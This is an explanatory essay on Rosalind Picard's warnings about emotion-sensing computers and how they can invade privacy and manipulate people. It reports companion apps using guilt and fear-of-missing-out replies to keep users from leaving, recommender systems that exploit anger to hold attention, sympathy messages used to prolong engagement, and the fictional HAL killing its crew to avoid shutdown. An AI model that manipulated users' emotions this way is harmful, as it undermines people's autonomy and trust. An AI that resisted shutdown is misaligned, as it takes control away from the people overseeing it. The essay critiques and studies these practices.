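# Rosalind Picard's early warnings about emotion-sensing machines, manipulation and privacy

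## Affective computing and the texts in which Picard discussed its dangers

Affective computing is the branch of computer science that deals with emotion. Its practitioners build machines that estimate what a person feels, display something resembling feeling, or try to change a person's mood. "Affect" is the psychologists' word for emotion and mood, including bodily and behavioural signs such as a smile, a tight grip or a sweating palm. Rosalind Picard, a professor at the Media Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named the field in 1995 and set out much of its early programme in a 1997 book. She also warned that such machines might expose feelings people would rather keep private, and that whoever controlled the machines might use those feelings to steer people's choices.

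Picard came to the subject from computer vision, where she worked on tools for searching and annotating video. In *Affective Computing* (2010), an article looking back on the field's beginnings, she recalled a newspaper profile of Manfred Clynes, the inventor of the "sentograph", a fixed button that recorded how finger pressure changed as people expressed joy, anger or reverence. Sigma Xi's *An Interview with Rosalind W. Picard* (2014) introduces her as founder and director of the Media Lab's affective computing group. The 2010 article lists her affiliations as MIT and Affectiva, a company that sells emotion-recognition software. So the warnings come from the field's leading advocate, who wanted the technology to succeed and later worked on it commercially.

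### Why a computer would need emotion

In *Affective Computing*, the book that established the field, Picard (1997) gave two main arguments against the view, held by most engineers of the mid-1990s, that emotion spoils reasoning. The two arguments lead to rather different machines.

Picard argued, among other things, that computers need emotion-like mechanisms of their own to make decisions. She drew on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's description of "Elliot", a patient who lost frontal-lobe tissue to a brain tumour. Elliot's intelligence was normal or better, but he compared possible appointment times endlessly and repeated bad decisions instead of learning from them. Damasio hypothesised that Elliot lacked "somatic markers", the good or bad feelings that healthy people attach to options and that let them drop most options without examining them. Picard thought the expert systems of her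 day resembled Elliot because they had huge sets of rules but no way to judge which ones mattered.

Her other argument concerns communication. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, at Stanford University, had rerun classic social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. People tend to judge someone's performance more kindly to that person's face than to a third party. Nass and Reeves found that participants likewise judged a computer's performance more kindly when that computer collected the evaluation than when a different one did. Even computer science students, who knew that the machine had no feelings, behaved this way. Picard reasoned that if people treat computers socially whatever they believe about them, a computer that cannot detect irritation is a poor partner. Her favourite illustration was a computer piano tutor that detects a pupil's frustration and slows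 the lesson before the pupil gives up.

The worries about privacy and manipulation come mostly from the argument from communication, because only that argument requires pointing a sensor at a person. A program that used something like somatic markers to prune its own search would not need to monitor anyone.

Picard defined affective computing slightly differently in the two early texts. *Affective Computing*, a 1995 Media Lab technical report with the same title as the later book, defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". The 1997 book has "deliberately influences". Picard does not explain the added word in the book's introduction, but a possible reason appears in the report, which remarks that computers, like all media, already influence emotions. Under the 1995 wording, a word processor that angers its user by crashing would qualify. The 1997 wording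 counts an influence on emotions only if somebody intends it, which makes the designer's purpose part of the definition. Manipulation, in the sense of influencing someone's feelings for another party's ends while bypassing the person's own judgement, can therefore fall within the field as Picard defined it.

### How a machine arrives at a guess

In the book's sixth chapter, Picard asked readers to take "emotion recognition" as shorthand for inferring an emotional state from what an outsider can observe and from reasoning about the situation. Only the person concerned has full access to the state.

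An experiment from her group shows what the inference involves. Picard's *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion*, published in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 2000, describes volunteers who solved easy visual puzzles as quickly and accurately as they could, in the hope of winning $100. At random moments the experimenters made the mouse seem to stick, which damaged the player's score. Sensors recorded skin conductivity, which rises as the skin sweats, and blood volume pressure, which follows the pulse. Software reduced each stretch of signal to features, a few numbers that summarise it. Raul Fernandez, a member of the group, then trained two statistical models for each player, one on stretches when the mouse stuck and one on stretches when it worked. Given a stretch that had not been used to train either model, his algorithm inferred which condition it came from. It did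 significantly better than a random choice for 21 of 24 players, though it remained far from perfect.

The models were hidden Markov models, a standard tool of speech recognition that Picard had already proposed in the 1995 report. Her example there has three states: interest, joy and distress. The model assumes that a person is in one state at any moment and that nobody can observe it directly. It contains two sets of probabilities:

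- the probability of moving from one state to another, so that joy may be likelier after interest than after distress;
- the probability of each observation given a state, for example a certain inflection of the voice given joy.

For a series of observations v₁, v₂, … the Viterbi algorithm finds the sequence of states s₁, s₂, … that makes the whole record most probable. Apart from a term for the starting state, this means maximising the product of Pr(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) × Pr(vₜ | sₜ) over all time steps.

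A system can also report a probability for each state instead of choosing one, and that probability depends partly on how common the state is. Suppose a stretch of signal is four times as likely under the "frustrated" model as under the "calm" one, but the user is frustrated only a tenth of the time. Bayes' rule gives a probability of frustration of (4 × 0.1) ÷ (4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9), or about 31 per cent, so the user is probably calm despite the signal. A program then has to act on this probability. Picard imagined software that offers help at a bad moment, detects the user's displeasure, stops interrupting and learns from the episode.

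Errors can enter at every step. The labels in the puzzle experiment recorded what happened to the mouse as a stand-in for what the player felt, and Picard conceded that a stuck mouse was likely but not certain to frustrate people. Signals are also ambiguous, because climbing stairs speeds up the heart just as a quarrel does. Bodily responses to the same emotion differ between people, and one person's responses vary from day to day. Picard proposed handling the differences between people by training the system on one individual at a time and giving it information about context, such as whether the wearer is climbing stairs. She took this approach from Nicholas Negroponte's advice about speech recognition.

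Another weakness is the limited list of possible answers. In the 2000 paper, Picard reported using breathing, pulse, skin conductivity and muscle tension to distinguish eight emotional states with 81 per cent accuracy, the best result from physiology until then. Random guessing would score 12.5 per cent. But the data came from one person, who deliberately expressed each state on 30 days, and the software had to choose one of the eight. The result gives little reason to trust such software to identify the feelings of a stranger who has an emotion not on the list, or two emotions at once.

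Picard held that no single signal is a trustworthy indicator of emotion. Her goal was for machines to match a human observer, "better than chance, but below 100% accuracy". By her account, people identify the right emotion from speech only about 60 per cent of the time when they choose from about eight emotions and cannot make out the words. How much the errors matter depends on the use. A mistaken lie detector can do much more harm than a piano tutor that misjudges a pupil and sets an exercise that is too easy.

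### Four kinds of computer and a missing row

The 1995 report sorts computers by two abilities, perceiving affect and expressing it.

| | Cannot express affect | Can express affect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot perceive affect** | I. Most computers of the time, with less ability in either respect than a dog | II. Computers with natural-sounding voices or expressive faces; technically the most advanced of the three affective kinds |
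| **Can perceive affect** | III. Computers that detect the user's state and adjust to it, as a good teacher would | IV. Computers that do both, which Picard expected to be truly "personal" and "user-friendly" |

None of the four kinds of computer has emotions that drive its behaviour. Picard thought the third kind would reassure people who disliked the idea of emotional computers, since it only perceives emotion. For privacy, though, it seems the least reassuring of the four, because it can perceive a person's state without giving any sign of doing so. The report contains a partial answer, a proposal that computers that read emotion should show people what they are reading.

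Picard considered adding a row to her table for whether a computer can induce emotions in its user. She left it out because computers and all other media already influence emotions, so the "cannot" half of the row would have been empty. The open question, she wrote, was "how deliberately, directly, and for what purpose?", and a table of yes-or-no abilities could not show such differences of degree and intention. Her reasoning was fair, but she went on to organise the report's applications around the table, so that scheme omitted the ability that matters most for manipulation. She discussed it only in passing, in her reply to a student who had asked whether the whole subject was "better left unexplored by humankind".

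Picard also left out computers that act on emotions of their own, a separate worry. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL, fears that the crew will disconnect it and kills all but one of them. Picard concluded that a machine able to express emotion would some day act emotionally, with tragic consequences. In a later journal article, *Affective Computing*, Picard (2003) recalled that she had expressed "serious doubt" in her book about machines that might actually have feelings.

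### The texts from 1995 to 2005

Picard's discussion of these dangers is spread over about ten years, and much of it appears in papers written mainly to promote the technology. In the 1995 report, it appears in a section headed "Things Better Left Unexplored?", between the models for recognising emotion and the proposed applications.

The fourth of the 1997 book's eight chapters, "Potential Concerns", is devoted to the subject. In the book's introduction, Picard promises to discuss ethical concerns and "less-than-desirable uses of this technology". According to the section headings reproduced by the bookseller TextbookRush, the chapter opens with what people expect of an interface and a section called "Juvenile Beginnings". It then covers privacy, the accuracy and objectivity of computers together with lie detection, symmetry between the two sides of an exchange, and the central control of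 emotion recognition. The later sections cover computers that act emotionally, who bears responsibility, whether computers might have rights, and advice for designers.

The four sections from "Human Privacy" to "Centralized Recognition and Control" deal most directly with privacy. Lie detection concerns what a machine may reveal against a person's wishes, and symmetry refers to the 1995 proposal about showing people what the machine has read. Centralised control is also relevant to manipulation, since a single body holding emotional readings of many people would have unusual means of influencing them. "Computers Acting Emotionally" and "Computer Rights?" relate to HAL, while the questions of responsibility and advice to designers apply to the whole subject.

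Picard lectured at MIT in December 1997 to mark the publication of *Affective Computing*. MIT News' *Picard lecture explores computers' affective potential* lists concerns raised there, including the invasion of privacy, the temptation to treat computers as people, and the possibility that computers might learn to feign affect and "manipulate or deceive us". No heading in the book mentions manipulation by name. The last chapter, on wearable computers, returns to privacy in a section called "Intimacy and Privacy".

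*Thinking About Emotional Machines*, a 1998 review in MIT Technology Review, credited Picard with awareness of the ethical dilemmas but judged that her book did not try to deal with them in any depth. The reviewer was mainly interested in whether machines could have kind hearts, and the review does not discuss privacy.

By 2000 the concerns applied to working prototypes. The *IBM Systems Journal* paper describes a program that soothed frustrated users, admits that the result was disturbing because companies could exploit it, and refers readers to chapter 4 for the "sensitive handling of affective information". In *Computers that recognise and respond to user emotion*, Picard and Klein (2002) described similar prototypes, which detected signs of emotion and offered support to distressed users. Jonathan Klein had built the soothing program with Picard and discussed its ethics in his thesis.

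Carson Reynolds, another of Picard's students, moved the work from listing concerns to testing people's reactions. In *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts*, a short 2004 paper for the main conference on human-computer interaction, Reynolds and Picard cited the 2002 article for its descriptions of harmful uses and complained that designers still had little to guide them. Their literature review had found no study that used ethical theory to evaluate affective systems, so they asked people to judge imagined systems, some with and some without an explicit statement of what the system would sense and who would see the results. In a separate chapter on displays that adapt to a user's emotion, they used calmness, autonomy and informed consent as the values for judging a design.

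The following year, in the MIT doctoral thesis *Adversarial uses of affective computing and ethical implications*, Reynolds (2005) examined systems used to hinder the person they sense. Most research in the field had assumed that information about emotion would benefit the user. Reynolds observed that people use technologies in ways their designers neither foresaw nor wanted, and ran experiments with systems that passed a person's affective signals to an adversary.

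Picard's group still presents several of these texts as its work on ethics. MIT Media Lab's *Statement of Policy for Research Experiments* lists chapter 4, the article with Klein and the 2004 paper with Reynolds. In the statement, the group classes privacy, autonomy, calmness and informed consent as near-term concerns, and whether it is wise to give artificial intelligence emotional capabilities at all as a longer-term question.

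## How machines that read emotion can invade privacy

The clearest example of the privacy problem in Picard's early writing is a scene she presented as an appealing use of the technology. In the 1995 report, she described someone saying "pleased to meet you" without a twitch of a smile, leaving the listener to wonder whether he means it. She asked readers to suppose that both people wear affective computers and allow them to try to recognise their emotions. The two devices can also exchange what they find, and one whispers in its owner's ear, "he's not entirely truthful".

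Picard expected people to find out quickly how reliable polygraphs are, since these lie detectors usually rely on heart rate, breathing and skin response. She also asked readers to imagine the effect on communication and perhaps on politics. Both people in her scene have agreed to take part. Without that agreement, the same process invades privacy. Software infers a hidden state from a person's bodily signals, a network sends the inference elsewhere, and somebody with other interests acts on it.

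### From a clammy hand to someone else's decision

People have poor control over some signs of emotion. Picard noted that society admires a good poker face and asked whether anyone can perfect a "poker body". Someone who keeps the nervousness out of her voice may still have a clammy hand. Ordinarily, another person has to take her hand to find out, and she will notice. According to Picard, a computer connected to a pulse, breathing or moisture monitor would have more access to such signs than most humans do.

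Her group's TouchPhone shows how this can happen with very simple equipment. In the 2000 paper, Picard described a telephone that measured how tightly the speaker gripped it and showed the pressure to the other party as a colour, from blue for a light grip to red for a strong one. The software did not interpret the colour. Picard tried the phone with four of her students. One student's colour became a steady red when she started asking research questions, but she thought nothing of it, because he might just have shifted his hand. He then told her that he was not trying to squeeze harder and that he thought a question had stressed him. In years of conversation he had never shown her such signs of stress. Picard counted this as a gain because the student chose to open up, though he had not chosen to turn the display red in front of his professor.

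The next step is to guess an emotion from the signal, and the uncertainty of that guess is easily lost. Carson Reynolds acknowledged this uncertainty when he told The Washington Times (2004) that researchers could make "educated guesses" about a person's emotional state. In Picard's scene, the listener hears a whispered judgment of a man's honesty with no probability attached, though the sensors may have recorded only that his heart sped up.

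Picard imagined a wearable computer that would record what its owner ate, did, looked at and felt during all waking hours, and she thought the record could be a tremendous resource for health research. She wanted its final interpretation and use left to the wearer and "those in whom the wearer confides", but a record can outlast that trust. *Physiological Data* (2024), an analysis of how others could misuse wearable sensors, warns that people may later use such data for completely different purposes. It also argues that combining bodily data with other kinds greatly increases what someone can predict from them. For example, a fast pulse at three o'clock may reveal much more when combined with a calendar entry for a meeting with a particular colleague.

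In 1995 Picard proposed that people wearing emotion sensors could protect their privacy by deciding whether to reveal anything, or by altering the signals their devices gave out. Office colleagues, for example, might see only disgust, pleasure, interest or no emotion at all. This defence works as long as the person being sensed owns the sensor. In the same report, however, she also suggested sensing an audience's response through chair arms and floors, which a theatregoer could not reprogram, and measuring how customers feel when they walk into a bank.

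### Correct readings and wrong ones

If the machine's reading of a speaker's emotion is correct, it exposes something he wanted to keep to himself. This need not be shameful. He may be hiding grief, or dislike of a colleague he has to work with. A mistaken reading reveals no secret, but it leaves him having to disprove a claim about his own mind. It does the most harm when people assume the computer is objective.

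A hypothetical example shows how common such mistakes could be. Suppose an employer questions 1,000 staff about a theft, and 10 of them lie. The employer's detector flags 90 per cent of the liars and clears 90 per cent of the honest staff.

| | Liars | Honest people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| **Cleared** | 1 | 891 | 892 |

The seller can truthfully advertise 90 per cent accuracy, yet about 92 per cent of the people the machine flags are honest. This happens because honest people outnumber liars by 99 to 1, just as frustration was rare for the user in the Bayes' rule example. If half the staff were lying, the same machine would flag 450 liars and 50 honest people, so nine out of ten accusations would be right.

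Even a better detector, one that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of honest people, would accuse about 10 of them along with the 9 liars. Retesting everyone it flagged would remove many errors if they were random, but someone whose hands sweat under any accusation would probably fail again. If a device worn all day had a 10 per cent error rate and its errors were independent, a person who had 20 honest conversations would have an 88 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

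A human supervisor may not catch these mistakes. *Unobtrusive Deception Detection*, a discussion of automated methods, notes that even experts detect lies at close to chance level, despite high confidence in their ability. This is part of the case for automation, but it also means the person checking the machine's result has little independent ability to judge it.

A more accurate emotion sensor leads to fewer false accusations but exposes more of what people want to hide. As the technology improves, an objection based only on its unreliability therefore weakens, while the privacy objection gets stronger.

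### What nine software users wanted

Picard's 2000 paper distinguishes two ways users can tell a computer how they feel. In "self-report", they stop what they are doing and press a button or choose from a menu, which gives them full conscious control over the message. In "concurrent expression", sensors detect the feeling while the user keeps working. Picard acknowledges that people might feel uneasy when a machine senses things they do not know they have expressed, and that many such sensors could seem obtrusive, especially with regard to privacy.

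While looking for ways to collect feedback on a large software package at MIT, Picard's group asked nine regular users what they would like. Five wanted a self-report button, and the other four wanted something to hit, squeeze or bang on, such as a beanbag or a pressure-sensitive mouse. One person chose a microphone that would monitor vocal stress, and nobody chose video (at least one user chose more than one option). Picard concluded that many people were not ready for machines that sense the face and voice, although these are the best-known channels of emotion between people.

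A survey of nine people can show very little. Even if 28 per cent of all users would happily accept a camera, a random sample of nine would include none of them about one time in twenty. These nine were not a random sample, and the survey asked them about feedback on software, not about employers or insurers. It does show that the wish for control came up as soon as the researchers asked.

Designers have a reason to override that wish, because people don't always report what they feel. Picard cited older classroom studies in which students could press a button to tell the lecturer they were confused. Students who were concentrating on what confused them forgot to press it. A camera can detect a furrowed brow even if the student forgets to report confusion or chooses not to.

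### Sensing on behalf of the other side

By 2004, Reynolds and Picard could cite a call for proposals from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, for an integrated system to recognise emotional states. Its title gave two purposes, "Enhancement of Human Performance and Detection of Criminal Intent". The same system was apparently meant to help the people it sensed and to treat them as suspects. According to Reynolds and Picard, the call emphasised technologies that work without users' consent or knowledge. The call is evidence that DARPA wanted such a system, but not that anyone built one or that it would have worked.

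Research in Picard's own group suggests what covert sensing could achieve at the time. In *Eliciting and Detecting Affect in Covert and Ethically Sensitive Situations*, a master's thesis that Picard supervised, Davis (2005) used an ordinary computer mouse to look for signs of emotion without drawing attention to the sensing. The mouse's speed and acceleration, compared with a baseline, correlated with arousal (how worked up a person is), but Davis found no relationship with valence (whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant). Somebody who secretly monitored office mice might learn that an employee was agitated, but not whether the cause was delight or rage. Davis chose the mouse because almost every desktop computer had one, and asked whether anyone should do this kind of sensing at all. By contrast, the group's earlier pressure-sensitive mouse, described in the 2000 paper, registered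 feedback only when the user deliberately pointed it at an icon.

Davis's other experiment tried to detect guilt. Participants played a game and reported their own scores, earning more money for higher scores. In one condition, a higher score also took money from a charity they had chosen, so cheating meant stealing from a cause they supported. Other conditions left the charity out or let it gain from high scores, and a control group had no opportunity to cheat. Because the experimenter could not see who had cheated, Davis estimated the average guilt in each group from the proportion who seemed to have cheated and from a separate survey asking other people how guilty they would feel. Skin conductance above baseline, measured while participants reflected on what they had done, correlated with these estimates. Two measures taken from the heart's electrical activity did not correlate well. The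 result suggests that measurements taken after a lie may help detect it, but a correlation with estimated group guilt does not show that a device could identify a guilty individual.

Davis's guilt study began as a joint project with Reynolds, whose doctoral thesis on adversarial uses Picard also supervised. For the thesis, Reynolds ran three experiments:

- In the quiz experiment, participants did a tedious task and could increase their pay by claiming to have solved more problems than they had.
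- In the interview experiment, some job candidates hid or distorted information. Candidates earned a reward for being hired, and interviewers earned one for hiring honest people.
- In the poker experiment, participants played a simple card game against an opponent who had extra information, either about their emotional signals or about the state of the game.

The people being observed had a motive to conceal something, and the adversary who received their signals stood to gain from finding it out. MIT Media Lab's *Moral Sensors*, which appears to describe the same project, adds that participants in each setting had different motives for doing well, some selfish and some charitable.

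Reynolds hypothesised that participants would perform worse with a system that sensed their emotions and transmitted them to an adversary than with a comparable system that did not, and that their ethical judgements of the two systems would differ significantly. The results were complex, and the context of use strongly influenced the ethical judgements participants reported.

Earlier work on the ethics of polygraphs had concentrated on how often the machine was right. Reynolds also considered context and power relationships. The same sensor, with the same error rate, could be acceptable in a poker game and oppressive in a job interview. Poker players expect their opponents to look for signs of a bluff, and they can leave the table. A job candidate has less freedom to refuse, because the person who wants the reading also decides who gets the job.

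### The dispute over faces and the European ban

Critics told Picard early on that people express emotion in such individual and variable ways that no machine could recognise it accurately. Picard (2003) replied by using her usual standard, human performance, which she pointed out varies a great deal. Most people can easily recognise emotion in someone swearing at a computer, which three-quarters of computer users in one survey admitted to doing. It is harder to write down the emotional state of the next person one happens to see. Her reply is reasonable for a program that helps an angry user, but it is less reassuring about surveillance, where the typical subject is a stranger showing no such obvious emotion.

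The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett has pressed the scientific objection to reading emotion from faces furthest. In an article on emotion-reading technology from EMBS, the biomedical society of the engineers' association IEEE, she cites an analysis in which people scowled on average about 35 per cent of the time when they were angry, which is more than chance. But a camera that detected every scowl and classified it as anger would still miss about 65 per cent of the anger. It would also mislabel people who scowled because they were concentrating, had heard a bad pun or had gas. Better cameras cannot solve this, because the errors come from inferring an emotion from a facial movement.

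Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies the effects of AI, says a widely cited review by Barrett and colleagues found "insurmountable difficulties" in reliably inferring specific emotions from pictures of faces. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their work, Stark and Hoey say that researchers disagree about what emotions are and which measurements can stand for them. They partly credit Picard's book with making it popular among computer scientists to match bodily changes to emotional ones.

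Picard's present position is closer to Barrett's than this criticism suggests. She told EMBS that her group does not detect feelings or conscious experience, only "signals that might be modulated by the underlying emotion". Both want several kinds of measurement, taken in context. Barrett thinks an accurate inference would require tracking signals from inside the body and perhaps the brain, along with the social situation, for long enough to learn how a particular person expresses emotion. Picard wants much more data, and more diverse data. This may well be the right way to correct wrong readings, but it requires far more intimate observation than a camera in a corridor. Picard's research on depression, for instance, combines wristband measurements with data on participants' texts and use of apps, which may be a fair exchange for patients who volunteer.

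The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 prohibits the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical and safety purposes. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban also covers recruitment, so a real employer could not copy Reynolds's interview experiment. It does not cover systems that check whether a driver is falling asleep, because the Act does not count fatigue or pain as emotions.

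The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the limited reliability of emotion recognition and partly by the imbalance of power at work and in education. The argument from power would still hold if emotion recognition became accurate. It also explains why the ban is limited to work and education, which leaves out some of the cases that worried Picard's group. A shop may still read emotions from its customers' faces if it follows the Act's rules for high-risk systems and informs the people concerned. Police and border authorities may use polygraphs and similar tools under the high-risk rules. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a European version of the DARPA project built only for those purposes.

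Picard's recent work is mostly medical. She co-founded Empatica, whose wristband detects certain seizures and alerts caregivers. But in the EMBS article, published no earlier than November 2022, she followed a point about monitoring and evaluating people in schools and businesses by saying that there were "real concerns" about emotion-sensing technologies and that these were "already happening in some parts of the world". Her "biggest worry" was that people whose main goal is to control others might use personal information to manipulate them and reduce their autonomy and freedoms. This worry concerns people who never get to choose whether or what to share, unlike the two willing people she imagined in 1995, who compared signals and could each keep some of them private.

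## How machines that influence emotion can manipulate people

Picard was fairly relaxed about manipulation when a student asked her whether affective computing was better left unexplored. She recalled in the 1995 report that she saw nothing wrong with computers that recognise or induce emotion, and told the student that the worst result "might be emotion manipulation for malicious purposes". Cinema, music, marketing and politics already manipulated emotion for good and bad ends, she argued, so computers might as well be used to understand it better. She thought recognising and inducing emotion were much less sinister than a machine like HAL acting on emotions of its own.

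This is a weak moral defence, because a harm's being common doesn't justify adding to it. It works better as a claim that computers would bring nothing new, but whether that is true depends on how they exert their influence.

### What a machine gains by watching the reaction

A program that deals with one person at a time can try an emotional appeal, observe the response and try a different appeal the next day. A film also influences emotion, but the audience knows it is watching a film, and everybody sees the same version regardless of how they react.

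Suppose that guilt, fear, flattery and sympathy each persuade a different quarter of the population. An advertiser who has to choose one appeal for everybody persuades 25 per cent of people. A program that can detect how each person reacts will find the right appeal within four attempts and can use it from then on, so it eventually persuades everyone. Real people are less predictable, and they get wary. Still, all four appeals are old, and the program's whole advantage comes from feedback about how each person reacts.

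Some evidence suggests that matching a car's voice to the driver's mood reduces accidents. In *Emotional Intelligence in Agents and Interactive Computers*, a set of slides from about 2005, Picard reported results from Jonsson and Nass at Stanford, who paired happy and upset drivers with an enthusiastic or a subdued car voice. Happy drivers had 2 accidents with the enthusiastic voice and 8.3 with the subdued one. Upset drivers had 9.6 with the enthusiastic voice and 6.3 with the subdued one. If half of all drivers were upset, the enthusiastic voice would be the better choice for everyone, with an average of 5.8 accidents, but matching the voice to the mood would lower the average to about 4.2. This use is benign, but someone selling loans could benefit from the same kind of matching.

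In her 2003 article, Picard gave a better answer to the charge that manipulating emotion is unethical. She asked whether it is wrong to notice that your boss is angry when he shouts at you, or to calm him down by telling him something he didn't know. He clearly wants you to notice. She accepted that the answer might be less simple if you detected his anger secretly and had "nefarious purposes" in changing it. Hardly anyone would condemn playing music to cheer up a friend, either. On this account, whether it is acceptable to influence someone's emotions depends on openness and purpose, not on whether politicians do it too.

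### Seventy players and a dull game

Picard's group had already found that a computer could change people's behaviour with a few sentences of sympathy. *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (Klein, Moon and Picard, 1999) described an experiment with 70 people who thought they were testing a new web game and had a chance of winning $100. The researchers deliberately made the game boring. They also told the players that success depended on intelligence, a strong incentive for a group of mostly MIT students, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handling frustration, Relational and Caring computers, Empathy*.

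Everyone played for five minutes. The game ran normally for 34 people, but for the other 36, simulated network delays froze their character on the screen while the clock kept running. Each player then answered questions from one of three programs, all friendly in tone and about equally long. After that, they had to play again for at least three minutes and could go on for up to twenty, with no prize for continuing.

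| Program | What it did between the games | Average length of the second game, for players who had had delays |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignore** | Asked closed questions about the game and none about feelings | 11 min 38 s |
| **Vent** | Let players describe the problem and how they felt | 9 min 0 s |
| **Empathy** | Asked mostly the same questions as the vent program, then responded to the frustration the player reported | 16 min 7 s |

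If a player reported a lot of frustration, the empathy program displayed a message saying it sounded as if the player had felt really frustrated and asking whether that was about right. It then displayed text saying that this must feel lousy and apologising for the computer's part in "giving you a crummy experience". The program had no sensor to detect emotion and relied entirely on what players reported.

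The empathy group played significantly longer than either of the others. Differences this large would occur less than one time in a hundred if the three programs were equivalent. The ignore and vent groups did not differ significantly, so the chance to complain did not explain the result.

Klein and his colleagues inferred from how long people kept playing that the program had relieved their frustration, but the players' own ratings of their frustration afterwards did not differ reliably between the three programs. Empathy also lengthened play among people who had had no delays and so had less frustration to relieve. Perhaps they were being polite in return, as people tend to be with computers. The explanation hardly matters for the question of manipulation, because the sympathy changed what people did either way.

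In the 2000 paper, Picard called these findings "disturbing". A visitor from a large computer firm had told her that his company's customers were more likely to buy the brand again if they had problems and received good support than if they had no problems. She pointed out that companies were increasingly rushing out products that were barely 80 per cent debugged, and that they might deliberately manipulate customers' feelings. A manager who considered both results might decide that apologizing to customers costs less than fixing the product.

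The experiment does not quite show that this would work. The empathy program fixed nothing, but the researchers had removed the delays from the second game, so players spent at least three minutes with a version that no longer froze before they could quit. Sympathy made people more willing to spend time on something that had recently frustrated them, but the experiment did not test whether they would have put up with more freezing. The visitor's story has a similar gap, because good support often includes solving the problem.

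Picard's slides also list "computational prozac" and "wind out of sails" among her concerns. Anger can lead a customer to return a faulty product and demand a refund, so a program that soothes her too early helps the manufacturer and harms the customer, even though she does feel better. Soothing her this way is harder to condemn than an outright lie, and harder for her to notice.

Picard and Klein defended the approach in 2002 by expanding the usual idea of users' needs to include emotional and social ones. On this view, a program that comforts a frustrated person serves her even if it cannot repair anything. They also discussed objections, and Picard later said that her book and the article with Klein covered ways in which affective machines might mislead customers or "assuage productive emotional states". Both the defense and the objections can be right about the same program. If someone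 has lost a file for good, comfort may be all that is left to offer, but if the manufacturer could restore the file, comfort may distract her from asking.

### Would the trick keep working?

In 2000, Picard answered "probably not", reasoning from the closest human case. If a customer service agent kept listening sympathetically but never did anything about the problem, "the customer would wise up quickly". She made an exception for an agent in the role of a friend, whose support might remain effective without solving anything. She did not expect such virtual friends to be ready for sale soon.

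The argument is plausible for a faulty printer, because the customer can see that it still jams and can buy another brand. It is weaker where manipulation only has to succeed once, as with a purchase, a donation or a cancelled complaint, or where nobody can easily check whether the problem has gone away. It also assumes that the agent repeats itself, but a program that observes reactions can stop using a line that no longer works.

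The exception for friends matters more, because people don't expect a friend to solve a technical problem. They want the support itself, so there is no unsolved problem to reveal the manipulation. In *Support for Human Emotional Needs in Human-Computer Interaction*, Klein, Picard and Riseberg insisted that technology should never replace contact between people, but thought it might "fill in gaps" when other people were unable to meet someone's emotional needs. Companies now present AI companions in a similar way.

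Picard's student Tim Bickmore soon tested a mild form of emotional influence. He built Laura, an animated character that encouraged people to exercise in a month-long programme. One version of Laura asked about users' feelings, responded with empathy and made small talk, while a control version gave the same encouragement without these social skills. Users rated the sociable Laura higher for trust, respect and liking, and were keener to keep working with her. The differences were significant after both 7 and 27 days.

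Users doubted that Laura had feelings or really cared about them, and the character was open about her limited abilities. They still rated her higher for caring, and this effect lasted at least a month. In her slides, Picard credits both versions with increasing physical activity, and the social skills with increasing bonding and the desire to continue. Here the bond served a goal that users had chosen, but a company that earns money from the time users spend could use it for a different goal.

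Some companies appear to manipulate their users' emotions. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined how companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something she would miss. In experiments with American adults, people who received such replies sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. They stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to leave the app for good, which gives some support to Picard's "wise up" argument even for companion apps.

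Evidence on dependence is more mixed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Heavier users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but let people choose how much to use it, so loneliness may just as easily have caused the heavy use as resulted from it. Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the friend exception by randomly varying how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. After a month, people showed signs of still wanting the contact, but the researchers found no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health. This fits Picard's guess that a friend's support can keep its influence, but casts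 some doubt on the idea that such a friend meets an unmet need.

### Farina's argument from accurate prediction

Many critics of emotion recognition concentrate on its mistakes. The philosopher Lydia Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* (2026), argues that fixing the mistakes would create a new problem. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Suitably designed AI systems can manipulate people's emotions and the behaviour that follows from them.
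2. Emotions influence practical deliberation, in which people check their motives against their own beliefs and desires.
3. Such systems can therefore interfere with people's deliberation.
4. Deliberation is what justifies calling a person autonomous.
5. Such systems can therefore restrict autonomy.

Farina relies on two rival accounts of emotion for the second step. On the stronger account, our moral judgements are emotions and reasoning only justifies them afterwards, so whoever controls the emotion controls the judgement. On the weaker account, emotions make our values more noticeable to us, so someone who tampers with our emotions affects which values we act on and, in time, perhaps which ones we hold.

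Farina's main example is a recommender system, which selects what people see on a platform. The system learns that a user stays online longer when angry and which articles make her angry, so it keeps showing her those articles without her knowing why. Farina adopts Michael Klenk's view that manipulation can result from carelessness as well as intent. A company could therefore manipulate people with a system designed only to increase screen time. The words "deliberately influences" in Picard's 1997 definition arguably don't cover such carelessness, although the system would still meet the definition as computing that relates to emotions.

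The argument is valid, but it shows only that manipulation is possible, and Farina herself says that it need not happen to everyone or every time. The role of accuracy is also less clear than her title suggests. Accurate prediction is not enough for manipulation, since a husband may know exactly what will enrage his wife and avoid it. It may not be necessary either. A recommender could learn that a certain kind of article keeps a user online without ever classifying her as angry. Accuracy gives a manipulator more power by showing what will influence a person and whether the attempt worked. The wrong seems to lie in the hidden purpose, much as in Picard's example of the angry boss.

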